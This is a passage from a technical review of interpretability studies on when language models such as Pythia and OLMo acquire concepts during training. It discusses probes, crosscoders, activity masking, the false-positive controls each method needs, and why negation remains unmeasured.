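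The readout in Pythia changed most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training (roughly steps 500 to 1,600). To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the models' answers caught up sooner with what a probe could detect, while the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, but the result is good evidence that a slow readout can delay behaviour. A delay between when a feature appears and when the model uses it therefore doesn't prove that overlapping representations are interfering with each other.

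The size of such a gap is hard to measure. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a probe for subject–verb agreement in the 410-million-parameter Pythia improved fastest around step 297, while the model's own grammar score improved fastest around step 1,414. But the last word before the verb is enough to predict whether the verb will be singular or plural with 84.7% accuracy, and the probe didn't pass that level until about step 1,000. Before then, it may have been using that word instead of the subject, so the real gap could be much smaller.

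Wang and colleagues also measured when training affected each concept. They calculated how much of the loss gradient pointed along the concept's directions, and corrected for what a probe with random labels would show. This measure had more than one peak in about 45% of layer-concept pairs. Its first peak came before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 of 12 in the one-billion-parameter model. The point at which half of the measure's total had accumulated came before that improvement for only four concepts in each model. The repeated peaks are some evidence against a single moment of learning, but whether the gradient measure comes before the probe's improvement depends on which point is used to date it.

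Sometimes the skill really is missing, as suppression largely was in the naming task when accuracy was lowest. Even after suppression had developed, it did not depend entirely on one head. When Dahiya and Blondin disabled the main suppressing head in the fully trained models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%. Other components evidently contribute, so the skill may not emerge at the same time as a particular feature or head.

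### Masking activity to see what a model needs

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) started from the model's predictions. They split a layer's activity into components, gave each a weight between 0 and 1, and searched for the smallest total weight that preserved a chosen target. They did this for eight checkpoints and six layers of each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B.

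Preserving the activity itself required keeping 73% of the maximum total weight. Preserving the model's predictions required only 6.6%, with accuracy falling by 0.8 percentage points. In the second case, the masked activity reproduced only about 4% of the original variation. Most of what a layer contains therefore seems to matter little for the next token. Crosscoders learn to rebuild activity, so they may date the appearance of features that the model hardly uses.

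The method doesn't yet show when individual concepts appear during training, despite the paper's title. Bernas and colleagues say they did not estimate the first checkpoint at which a mask becomes good enough, or follow particular components from one checkpoint to the next. To study negation this way, a mask would have to preserve the effect of "not" in minimal pairs, because it could keep almost all of a model's predictions on ordinary text while entirely removing the model's ability to handle negation.

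### False positives and their controls

Probes can find things a model has not learned. Even in an untrained network, random attention mixes some information about each word into later positions, which is why the probe for repeated names already worked well at step 0. The controls below address different errors, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
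| The information was there before training | Run the same probe on the random starting weights |
| The probe memorises a label for each word | Train a second probe on random labels, one per word, and subtract its score |
| A nearby word gives the answer away | Train a classifier on the words alone |
| The model doesn't use the information | Remove the direction and compare with removing random directions |

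Wang and colleagues used the random-label control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. This control measures how much a probe can memorise, but it doesn't remove a real link between the last word and the verb. Wang and colleagues' probe could therefore pass the control and still do no better than a baseline that uses only the last word.

A crosscoder may split one feature into several, and Ge and colleagues found that this happened to some highly active features. If a feature for "not" split into one for questions and one for statements, the one that appeared later would look like a new skill. A crosscoder may also merge unrelated features, so that an early onset belongs to something other than the skill being studied. Ge and colleagues argue that merging would make the crosscoder reconstruct the model's activity less accurately and make its features harder to interpret, and they saw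 no sign of this.

The crosscoder may also make the gradual broadening of one feature look like its replacement by another. The strengths f(x) are the same for every checkpoint, so the length of a feature's direction can change during training while the relative strength of its response to different words stays fixed. If a real feature first responded only to "not a" and later to negation in general, the crosscoder would probably represent this as one feature fading and another appearing.

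Researchers can check a dictionary by retraining it from other seeds, since He and colleagues note that different seeds produce partly different features. They can also test whether it reconstructs checkpoints it wasn't trained on, as He and colleagues did with a dictionary of readout weights. The most direct check is to remove the feature at each checkpoint and see whether the behaviour changes.

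### What remains unmeasured for negation

No published study appears to have used crosscoders, masks or probes for quiet features to follow negation through training. Negation isn't among the 12 concepts in Wang and colleagues' main analysis, *Crosscoding Through Time* tests only subject–verb agreement, and Naidu and colleagues used no ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues found that OLMo 2 became sensitive to negation early in training, but they measured this from the model's outputs and ran their probe for negated phrases on a finished model.

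A probe for negation would need an additional control, because it could succeed just by detecting the word "not". Sentences that negate the target word and sentences that don't should both contain "not", as in "an animal that is not an amphibian" and "an animal, not a plant, that is an amphibian". The probe would then have to classify, from the activity at "amphibian", whether the "not" applies to that word. Without such pairs, the probe might only show when the model starts carrying "not" forward to later words, which could be long before it negates anything.
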